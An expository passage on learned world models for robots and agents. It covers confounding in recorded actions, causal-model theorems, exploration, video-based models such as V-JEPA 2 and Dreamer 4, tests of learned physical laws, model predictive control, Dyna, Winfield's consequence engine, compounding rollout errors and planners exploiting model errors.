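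A model can also predict abstract features of a scene. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip instead of their pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta then used about 62 hours of robot video to train a version that takes a robot arm's actions into account. To give the arm a new task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for actions whose predicted features are close to those of the picture. In Meta's comparison, planning took about 16 seconds per action, against four minutes with a model that generated video, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

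This suits a robot whose missions change, because the features don't come from any one reward. But a picture can't express every mission, and the features may omit something that matters, such as whether a cup is hot. A builder who can list the likely missions can check for such omissions by training the model to predict a separate reward for each mission. If the model can't learn to predict one of these rewards from its features, the builder has good reason to suspect that the features omit something that mission needs.

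## Training a model to predict actions it has not seen

A model can include the right variables and still be wrong about what the robot's actions do. Its accuracy depends on the experience it learned from, which never covers everything the robot might try. Holland wanted his agent to predict the consequences of "tried and untried actions", but an action can be untried in several ways, some of which make its consequences much harder to predict.

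### Three kinds of untried action

The easiest kind of untried case to predict is a familiar action in a new situation, such as pressing the switch in cell 45 under a new arrangement of the other doors. The delivery robot can ignore the other doors because door 7 responds only to its own switch. In a building with an airlock, where door 7 stays shut while door 1 is open, ignoring door 1 would lead to wrong predictions.

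Another kind is a new sequence of familiar actions. Suppose the robot has gone south from cell 35, pressed the switch in cell 45, gone north from cell 45 and driven east through door 7 while it was open, each on a different day. It can predict the whole trip by composition, using the predicted result of each action as the starting point for the next. From any starting state there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten actions, and the robot can predict the outcome of every one with its 1,048 model entries.

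Composition works only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. If door 7 closes by itself after ten seconds, the robot may have seen each step succeed separately and still find the door shut when it arrives. A learned model also makes small errors at each step, which can grow over a long rollout.

Objects can also appear in new combinations. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes earlier work on world models for unseen combinations, which relied on the assumption that one object could replace another without changing how the world works. The delivery robot relies on this assumption if it uses the same four entries for every door.

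The hardest untried actions to predict are those unlike any the robot has taken. Suppose a robot has braked from 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and its builder wants to know how far it will travel when braking from 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it stopped in 0.125 metres from the lower speed and 0.5 metres from the higher one. A model that copies the closest example predicts 0.5 metres, and a straight line through the two measurements gives 1.25 metres. The formula for constant braking, distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration), gives the correct distance of 2 metres.

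All three methods fit the records perfectly, so the records can't show which one to trust. The builder trusts the law because it has worked for many other moving objects. Even so, the law's prediction will be wrong if the wheels start to skid at 2 metres per second.

Some actions are unrelated to anything the robot has experienced. If the builder adds an unlabelled button to the robot's control panel, the robot can't learn what the button does by driving. It has to press the button, or somebody has to tell it.

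### What recorded behaviour leaves out

Recordings of other people's actions are convenient training data, but they can mislead the model because people usually have reasons for what they do, and those reasons may also affect what happens next.

Suppose an operator steers the delivery robot for its first few months. The power to door 7 is now unreliable and on only half the time. The operator can usually hear whether the motor is humming, and mostly presses the switch when it is. The robot has no microphone, so its recordings contain the presses and the door's movements but not the hum. Over 1,000 visits to cell 45 with door 7 closed, the following happens.

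| Power | Visits | Presses | Presses that open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Off | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 450 |

In the recordings, 90 per cent of presses open the door. But if the robot takes over and presses on every visit, the door will open only 50 per cent of the time. The power is a confounder because it affects both the operator's decision to press and whether the door opens. Ten times as many recordings would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 90 per cent.

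Researchers on causation write *do(press)* for a press that someone imposes from outside, whatever the circumstances. The two probabilities differ because they give different weights to the power being on:

P(open | press) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

P(open | do(press)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The power was on for 90 per cent of the operator's presses, but is on for only 50 per cent of all visits. If the robot had also recorded whether the power was on, it could have worked out the effect of pressing in each condition and used the second calculation. Watching the operator is therefore enough when the recorded state includes every common cause of the action and the outcome, and the operator sometimes took each action in each condition. A builder can rarely be sure of this with a human operator, who may be reacting to a sound, a smell or something a colleague said.

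Recordings can also leave the direction of an effect unclear. For example, a lamp above door 7 might nearly always be lit when the door is open and dark when it is closed. The door might control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might control the door. Both explanations can reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, but they predict different results if the robot turns on the lamp.

Recordings contain only the actions people took. A model can predict an impossible result for an action missing from its recordings, just as Q-learning can overestimate the value of such an action.

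### Causal models and changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must know what causes what, not just make good predictions, to perform well after a large enough range of changes to its environment.

They define a causal model as a graph showing which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. Their agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, whose success also depends on the environment. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable without regard to the others, such as forcing a door open or moving an object five centimetres, or random mixtures of these.

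If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that influences its success. This holds for almost all tasks of this type in which the best decision depends on the environment. The exceptions occur only with finely tuned probabilities.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. To see how this works, suppose the delivery robot has to choose between a short route through door 7 and a long way round, before it can see the door. It scores 1 for taking the short route when the door is open or the long one when the door is closed, and 0 otherwise. Left alone, the door is open with probability *p*. We tell the robot that somebody will force the door open with probability *q*, and will otherwise leave it alone. The door is then open with probability

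q + (1 − q) · p

and the robot should switch to the short route when this reaches 0.5. If we raise *q* gradually and the robot switches at 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* must be 0.2.

Now we tell the robot that the power will be off all day, and it switches at 0.5 instead of 0.375. This implies that *p* has dropped to 0, so the power influences the door. If we tell it that someone has fixed the lamp permanently on, the switching point stays at 0.375, which implies that the lamp does not influence the door. We have learned the direction of both effects from the robot's choices alone.

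Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also considered agents whose results fall short of the best possible by a limited amount. The causal model recovered from these agents' decisions is approximate and may omit weak effects. For small shortfalls, the limit on the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision after any of these changes, for any measure of success that depends on the variables in the model.

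No training method can therefore produce such an agent from data that don't determine the causal structure. With only recordings of the lamp and the door, every method must either make a further assumption or risk being wrong about the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

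The theorem assumes that the agent performs well after every local change to every variable, and few missions require that much. A robot that will never encounter a tampered lamp doesn't need to know that the lamp is only an indicator. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned a less complete causal model.

The theorem also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet, so it does not apply to a robot that opens doors. Richens and Everitt thought the proof could be extended, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" means that a decision affects success by changing the environment, as when the robot opens a door.

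### Random and directed exploration

The simplest way to separate an action from the reasons for it is to choose the action at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to press on each of its 1,000 visits to cell 45, it will press about 500 times, and the power will be on for about half of these presses. The recorded success rate will be close to the correct 50 per cent, even though the robot has no information about the power.

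A robot that acts at random rarely gets far, though. If it picks among five actions at random, it has a 1 in 625 chance of taking the four correct steps to the storeroom in a row. If some part of the building could be reached only by ten particular actions in a row, the chance would be about 1 in 9.8 million per attempt. The robot would collect thousands of examples of driving into nearby walls and almost none from the far side of the building.

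Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent can explore more deliberately before it has a mission. In the first phase, the agent records states and actions but receives no reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from its records, without further trials. An opponent may choose the most difficult reward function, so the agent can't neglect any part of the world that might matter. Jin and colleagues point out that it must try every "significant" state-action pair enough times. This excludes pairs the agent could hardly ever reach, because they can contribute little to any mission.

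An agent can explore by inventing its own reward. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the invented reward is larger where the agent is more uncertain, so planning to maximise it leads the agent towards places it knows little about. The delivery robot could do the same with its partial model by planning a route to the switch it has pressed least. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly targets the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, because that error matters for later planning. The number of trials required in its analysis is lower than in the one by Jin and colleagues.

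When the agent has a separate record for each state, these methods deal with untried actions by trying them. By the end of the exploration phase, the agent has tried every significant action, so this is not the prediction that Holland had in mind. The approach is also unsuitable for a hostile world, where some significant actions cause damage.

The linear version comes closer to predicting untried actions. It describes each state and action by *d* known features and assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on them. The number of episodes needed then grows roughly as d³H⁶/ε², where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the allowed shortfall in the final policy. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, because what the agent learns about a feature applies wherever that feature occurs. But doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes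 needed by 64, and the guarantee holds only if someone has chosen the right features.

### Video with a small amount of action data

A robot's own trials are slow and expensive, while the internet contains enormous amounts of video. Most of this video shows how objects fall, roll and block each other, but doesn't record actions in a form that a robot could use. With two systems from 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn most of what it needs from such video, and then learn the effects of actions from a much smaller set of recordings.

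*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the Meta system that predicts features instead of pixels. The researchers trained a network on about a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network, on under 62 hours of recordings, to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves.

The recordings came from DROID, a public collection in which people steered Franka robot arms by remote control. The network received no information about what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded. Each action was a list of seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter of a second.

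Assran and colleagues tested the trained model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any training data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates people. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on all of DROID. Each system made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
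|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The differences for the cup are too large to attribute to chance, but the individual figures are imprecise. A success rate of 65 per cent over 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 82 per cent. This imprecision may explain why the arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one.

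These tests mostly involved familiar actions in new situations. The rooms and objects were new, but the type of arm was the same, and the researchers limited the planner to movements of up to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. They also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages for picking up and placing, so the system didn't have to discover the sequence itself. The model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move, so they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

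The model's predictions were useful but not very accurate. In one example, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, while the model's top-rated action was about 5 centimetres in the same direction. An arm that takes a new observation after each movement can recover from an error like this.

The other system, Dreamer 4, learns to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. To measure how much action data it needed, they gave several versions all the video but only some of the mouse and keyboard actions. They scored how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, setting 0 as the score of a model trained without actions and 100 as the score of one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the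 model scored 53 on a measure based on pixel errors and 75 on one that compares the structure of the images. With 100 hours, it scored 85 and 100.

In a further test, they withheld actions from whole regions of the game. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and two other regions, the Nether and the End, which look completely different and contain different materials. The model saw video from all three but received actions only for the Overworld. In the other two, it scored 76 and 80 on the same two measures, so most of what it had learned about the effects of keys and mouse movements carried over to them.

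The model needed video of the Nether, since a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether poorly. The predictions in these tests covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play.

Dreamer 4's training data came from people with goals, so it could be confounded in the same way as the robot operator's recordings. Hafner and colleagues therefore hid the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the next frame, so only actions could directly influence the prediction. They also trained that part on an unselected sample of the recordings, because training it only on successful attempts would have made its predictions too optimistic.

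Hafner and colleagues then had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several Minecraft models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best earlier model. Building tasks failed in Oasis because, after the player placed a few blocks, the model filled in large structures that the player had not built. We would expect this from a model that had learned that people who place a few blocks usually go on to build something. Hafner and colleagues attribute it more generally to a lack of understanding of the game's mechanics.

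Finally, they trained an agent by letting it practise inside the model, with no access to the game itself. Its training used the actions for all 2,541 hours. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron one 29 per cent of the time. It found a diamond in about seven games (0.7 per cent). Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find one. Finding a diamond required more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so even seven successes are good evidence that practice on predicted experience can produce long, useful sequences, though the method was still very unreliable at that length.

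### Testing video models on physical laws

Neither system had to predict a new kind of action. That would require something like the braking law, and researchers have tested whether models learn such laws from video.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a simulator that produces clips of simple shapes moving in two dimensions, following classical laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. Because the simulator could produce unlimited clips, they could test whether more data and larger models would help. Their models predicted perfectly within the range of the training data, and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed outside that range, even with larger models and more data.

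They called the models' behaviour "case-based", because the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In judging closeness, the models gave most weight to colour, then size, velocity and shape. That order is nearly useless for mechanics, because an object's motion depends on its velocity and not on its colour. A model like this would make the 50-centimetre prediction for the delivery robot's brakes.

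These were small models trained on artificial clips. Commercial video generators have since become much better at realistic motion, but this is weak evidence that a model has learned a law. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when someone asks for a video of a falling apple, the apple may fall because the request mentioned falling. The request already states the outcome, which is another form of confounding.

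*PhysWeep* (2026) tests the case-based hypothesis on ready-made video generators by varying a physical quantity, such as how fast a pendulum swings, and measuring it in the resulting clips. With the LTX-Video generator, only one of 110 attempts at pendulums outside the normal range produced a clip that passed the checks for inclusion. A builder who wants to know whether a generator follows a physical law may therefore first have trouble getting a clip worth measuring.

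Results are better for puzzles with simple rules. *ViDecide* (2026) reports on video models that solve puzzles by generating a clip of the solution. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the models trained on puzzles with up to three boxes and were tested on puzzles with four and five. In FlowFree, where the player joins matching dots, they were tested on a larger board than any they had trained on. A model that generated the whole clip at once solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame after another solved 32 to 51 per cent, and further training raised this to between 38 and 74 per cent.

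Generating frames in order probably helps because each move in these puzzles depends on the current board, so a model that has learned the effect of one move can apply it repeatedly. The result suggests that video models can learn this kind of composition. But the larger puzzles used only familiar kinds of move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models can predict new kinds of action.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

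A model can also predict extremely well without containing a usable law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

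To test whether the network could put this knowledge to another use, they trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best matched the network's predictions. They repeated this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

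Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned different rules of thumb for different parts of the data. This would be a serious defect in a spacecraft's world model. Firing an engine adds a force to those already acting on the craft, so a model that has those forces wrong can't reliably predict the result.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this accurately enough to work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead. To stop small errors from building up, they added random noise to the past positions during training.

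The network then predicted orbits well, but still without using forces. When it was given 100 past positions, its internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit. It fitted a curve to the orbit and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, its activity matched the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network given 100.

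Two positions are enough because Newton's laws allow a simple calculation over a short time Δt:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The difference between two successive positions shows how fast the planet is moving, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A model that uses both can predict the effect of an engine by adding the engine's acceleration to gravity's. One based on the formula for an ellipse has no term for an engine, so it would need observations of the new path to fit another curve.

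The network that fitted ellipses nevertheless predicted more accurately, because using many positions averages out the noise. A builder who compared the two networks only on new orbits would have chosen that one, although the force-based network is probably better for predicting the effects of an engine. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model based on forces would work better in situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this. Their problem was also easier than the original one. Every orbit in their data had the same sun, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position and not on an unknown mass.

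### Holding out actions

The usual way to test a learned model is to set aside some recorded episodes and measure its errors on them. The orbit experiments show that this can favour a model that is worse at predicting untried actions. The set-aside episodes contain the same kinds of action as the training data, chosen for the same reasons. To test a model on untried actions, a builder has to remove some actions from the training data altogether.

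*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes an image experiment that provides a convenient template. It used pictures of circles that varied in background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small), giving eight combinations. The researchers trained an image generator on one combination and the three that differed from it in a single respect. When asked for the other four, the generator produced them well, although it had seen only their individual features in training.

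For a robot arm, the three properties could be speed (slow or fast), load (empty or full) and direction (left or right). The builder would proceed as follows:

1. Record all eight combinations, letting chance decide which one the arm performs each time, so that no operator's reasons get into the data.
2. Train one model on slow, empty movements to the left and on the three combinations that differ from these in one respect. Train a second model in the same way on all eight, with the same total number of recordings.
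3. Test both models on new recordings of the four combinations that the first model has never seen.
4. On the same recordings, measure the error of a crude prediction, such as that the arm will do whatever it did in the most similar training example.

Suppose the crude prediction is wrong by 10 centimetres on average, the first model by 4 and the second by 2. The first model has achieved (10 − 4) ÷ (10 − 2), or 75 per cent, of the improvement that direct experience would have given. The builder should also check the first model on new recordings of the four combinations it trained on. If its error there is already close to 4 centimetres, the model needs more data or a better design, and the missing combinations are not the main problem.

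To test sequences, the builder can leave out every recording in which the gripper closes and a fast movement follows, while keeping many examples of each alone. To test a new kind of action, the builder can leave out all fast movements. A model that does well on new combinations may still fail on a new kind of action, as the video models did outside their range. If it fails, the builder can restrict the planner to slow movements, much as Meta restricted its arm to 13 centimetres, or record some fast movements under supervision and retrain the model.

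## Evaluating predicted outcomes and choosing an action

A model that predicts untried actions well still doesn't choose one. To get from predictions to behaviour, the delivery robot can repeat this procedure before every action:

1. Observe the present state.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the model.
4. Score the predicted outcomes.
5. Take the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
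6. Go back to step 1.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Suppose the robot is in cell 35, its errand is to the storeroom in cell 36, and door 7 is closed. If it looks four actions ahead, it has 5⁴ = 625 sequences to compare, including these:

| Sequence | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| East, east, east, east | Stays in cell 35 | 0 |
| North, east, south, west | Cell 25, cell 26, blocked by a wall, cell 25 | 0 |
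| South, press, north, north | Cell 45, door 7 opens, cell 35, cell 25 | 0 |
| South, press, north, east | Cell 45, door 7 opens, cell 35, cell 36 | 0.729 |

Only the last of the 625 reaches the storeroom, so the robot goes south and then plans again from cell 45. Nothing else moves in this building, so the new plan is the rest of the old one. But if a passer-by had opened door 7 in the meantime, a robot that carried on with the old plan would press the switch and close the door, while one that looked and planned again would go north.

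There are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions, too many to check, so planners usually check only a sample. Even for the four-step errand, 625 sequences drawn at random have only a 63 per cent chance of including the one that works. The cross-entropy method improves on this by drawing a batch of sequences, keeping those with the best scores, and drawing the next batch from sequences similar to those. This helps if scores rise gradually as sequences get better. On the storeroom errand, 624 sequences score 0, so the scores don't show which of them are close to the one that works.

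### Recognising a goal and judging progress

Holland distinguishes two ways of using a simulated outcome. If the outcome is a state the agent already wants, the agent can carry out the actions that led to it, and "search and simulation alone are enough". In the second case, which he calls "much more complex", the agent has to judge how much an outcome is likely to contribute to the mission, so it also needs evaluation, storage and retrieval.

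The four-step search is an example of the first case, because the robot only has to recognise cell 36. If it can look only three actions ahead, every sequence scores 0 and it has no reason to go south. It then needs an evaluator, a function that estimates how good a state is for the mission. The transition function can't supply that estimate, because it doesn't depend on the mission.

The robot can use the action values from the start of the errand to evaluate predicted outcomes. If it goes south, presses and goes north, it ends in cell 35 with the door open. That state is worth 1, because the next action can complete the delivery, so the sequence scores 0.729 after discounting over three steps. Three attempts to go east also end in cell 35, but with the door closed. That state is worth 0.729, or 0.531 after discounting. The robot therefore goes south, although it never simulates reaching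 the storeroom.

A designer can write an evaluator by hand, but one that seems plausible may be useless. For example, scoring by distance to the storeroom gives both of these final states the same score and treats the necessary move south as a step backwards. Claude Shannon had more success with chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he proposed stopping the search after a few moves and scoring the position mainly by its pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. MuZero learned its evaluator instead of using a hand-written one.

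Some missions have no final state. A robot that must keep a hospital ward supplied all day can't search for a finished state, so it has to compare the predicted states at the end of each rollout.

Learning an evaluator brings back some of the work of learning what every action is worth, but the evaluator doesn't have to be as accurate as a policy that acts without looking ahead. In the three-step example, it only has to rate the open door above the closed one by enough to rank the right sequence first.

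### Dyna and planning at decision time

The robot can also simulate actions in advance. Richard Sutton proposed this method, called Dyna, in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1990). After each real action, a Dyna agent updates its values and its model. It then picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict the result of an action in each, and updates its values as though it had taken those actions.

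Suppose the robot has reached the storeroom once, its learning rate is 1, and its model contains only the four steps of that trip. The trip gives the last action its correct value of 1 and leaves the other three at 0. Ordinary Q-learning needs three more trips to correct those three values. If the robot instead repeatedly picks one of the four steps at random and uses the model to update that action's value, it will correct all three after an average of 12 simulated updates, without leaving the storeroom.

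Replaying recorded steps would do the same, as Watkins and Dayan pointed out with their deck of cards. But a model that generalises, such as the robot's list of switches and doors, also lets the robot practise the errand under the 2,047 arrangements of the other doors that it has never encountered.

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018) describes an agent learning a route through a small maze with 47 states. Without simulated updates, the agent needed about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. With five simulated updates after each real action, it needed about five runs, and with 50 it needed about three.

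A Dyna agent has already practised in its model, so it can look up what to do when it has to act. This suits a machine that must react quickly. Dreamer 4 also practises in advance, inside its Minecraft model. Planning at decision time is slower per action, but it uses all its computation on the present state and can respond to a new mission immediately. A Dyna agent must practise again for a new mission, though it needs no real trials to do so.

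In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tested decision-time planning with a learned model on four simulated tasks. Their system, PETS, starts with one trial of random actions and trains its model on the results. At every step of the next trial, it samples action sequences by the cross-entropy method, simulates each one 20 times with the model, and takes the first action of the best sequence. After the trial, it retrains the model on everything it has recorded.

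On all four tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a leading model-free method. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed 125 times less experience than PPO and eight times less than SAC, another model-free method. PETS added up the predicted rewards within its horizon, without a learned policy or evaluator. That sum is enough when a task gives useful reward at nearly every step, as running does.

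### The consequence engine

On Robohub, Winfield described a system that uses this procedure on real e-puck robots. The system, which he and Blum call a consequence engine, simulates possible actions and vetoes the bad ones.

Winfield's book chapter *Robots with internal models*, which shares its main title with Holland and Goodman's paper, describes a hand-written evaluator. In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The simulator predicts what will happen to each of them, and the evaluator scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

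| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her at low speed, which stops her from falling into the hole.

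Blum and Winfield tested this with a second robot in place of the person and a marked area in place of the hole. The robot with the engine prevented the other from reaching the hole in every run. They then added a third robot, also heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot with the engine no rule for choosing which to save. Winfield (2014) reports in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that it saved one of the others in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

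The robot had time to save at least one of the other two. In the failed runs, it set off towards one, detected the other, changed direction and lost too much time. This can happen when a robot replans at every step. If two plans have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the situation can reverse their order, and the robot loses time with each reversal. A small penalty for changing plans would probably have helped, as would choosing at random and then sticking to the choice.

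*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a later paper from the same project, compares the engine with a reactive controller. Five robots wandered around a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide, and a sixth had to get from one end to the other without letting any of them come within 22 centimetres. The researchers ran each controller 54 times on real robots.

| | Reactive controller | Consequence engine |
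|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The engine almost eliminated close encounters, but the trip took about 60 per cent longer. Prediction may not explain all of the improvement, because the two robots had different information. The reactive robot had only infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres, so it couldn't detect a robot at the 22-centimetre limit. The robot with the engine received every robot's position from a motion-capture system. A fairer comparison would have given the reactive robot the same positions and a rule for keeping away from the other robots.

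The simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 ten-second actions, in each half-second update. To save computation, the researchers left out distant destinations and distant robots, which reduced the number of simulated actions to about nine per update. They found that looking further ahead could be harmful even when there was time for it. In a crowded corridor, nearly every action eventually leads to a close encounter, so a robot that gave full weight to dangers far in the future would find no safe action and stay where it was.

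The other robots in these experiments had no simulators. When Mathias Schmerling gave simulators to two robots that were approaching each other, they sometimes kept moving sideways into each other's way, as pedestrians do, according to Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment*. When both robots have simulators, each robot's best action depends on what the other predicts about it, and a simulator that treats the other robot as a simple moving object doesn't account for this.

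### How errors grow during a rollout

The corridor robot had a good simulator and looked only about ten seconds ahead. Longer rollouts with a learned model are less reliable. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent, a 100-step rollout has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

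This calculation treats all mistakes alike, although some do not affect the errand. For quantities such as position and speed, knowing how large the error can become is more useful.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* gives a standard bound. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), the model's error on any single step is at most ε. The real world can magnify the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After each step, the total error is therefore at most the new error plus L times the old one:

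eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L · eₖ

Starting from an error of 0, this gives

eₖ ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose ε is 1 millimetre and the rollout has 100 steps. If L is 0.9, the error stays below 1 centimetre because earlier errors shrink at each step, as they do for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. If L is 1, the error can reach 10 centimetres. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 138 metres, which is too loose to be useful. Errors grow like this for a pole balanced on its end, where a slight difference in angle soon becomes a large one.

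The value of ε has to hold in every state the rollout reaches. This is a strong requirement because a rollout that has drifted may reach states unlike anything in the model's training data, where the model's error may be much larger than its builder measured.

The starting state can also be wrong. In the corridor study, the error between simulated and real paths grew steadily with time. The researchers attributed most of this error to the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees, so even a perfect model would have had it.

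Replanning limits compounding error, because each new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one. It can't help with a decision that depends on an event 100 steps away. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding error among the field's current problems and describes long unchecked rollouts as especially fragile when objects touch. A difference of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper closes on a cup or knocks it over, and what happens next is very different in the two cases.

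Researchers have tried to slow the growth of errors by changing what the model predicts. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which describes a model for controlling four-propeller drones, compared predictions made when the model received the true state before each step with those made when it received its own previous prediction. The gap between the two grew more slowly when the model worked with compact learned features than when it predicted the drone's state directly.

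Another approach is to predict a whole sequence at once, so that the model never uses its own output as input. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports a comparison between this approach and one-step prediction. Agents trained with a one-step model did clearly worse as the simulated horizon rose from one step to five. The researchers attributed this to compounding error, which the whole-sequence model avoided. A whole-sequence model can still be wrong about the distant future, but its early mistakes don't automatically cause later ones.

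### Why planners find the model's mistakes

The errors described so far have been accidental. A planner makes them worse because it searches for action sequences with high scores, and a sequence can score high either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose the robot compares plans that are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 among ten plans, 0.75 among 100, and 0.82 among 1,000. The highest estimate rises because a larger search finds larger errors, not better plans.

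Unfamiliar actions make this worse, because the model's errors are usually largest there. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans are familiar, with errors of about 0.02, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with errors of about 0.2. The highest predicted value will be about 0.56 among the familiar plans and about 1.0 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, although none is better than the rest. This problem is called model exploitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may exploit a flawed model's errors more as it plans more.

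An agent that acts in the real world can correct some of these errors by trying the plans, as it can with overestimated action values, but underestimates can last indefinitely. If the delivery robot's model contains a wall where there is a gap, the robot never plans to go through it and so never discovers the mistake. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a maze in which a shorter route opens after 3,000 steps. The ordinary Dyna agent never found the shorter route, but an agent that received a small bonus for trying actions it hadn't tried recently did.

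**Ensembles.** A planner is less likely to overrate a plan if it averages the predictions of several models, each trained on a different random sample of the records. If one of five models wrongly predicts a reward of 1 and the other four predict 0, the average is 0.2. PETS used five models, each of which also predicted how variable the outcome would be, and it did best on three of the four tasks. A single network that predicted variability generally came second, and an ensemble that didn't predict it came third. A single network that predicted only one outcome did worst.

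The models in an ensemble make different predictions where they have little data, but they can all make the same error if it comes from the data. If the robot trained five models on the operator's recordings of door 7, all five would overestimate how often pressing the switch works.

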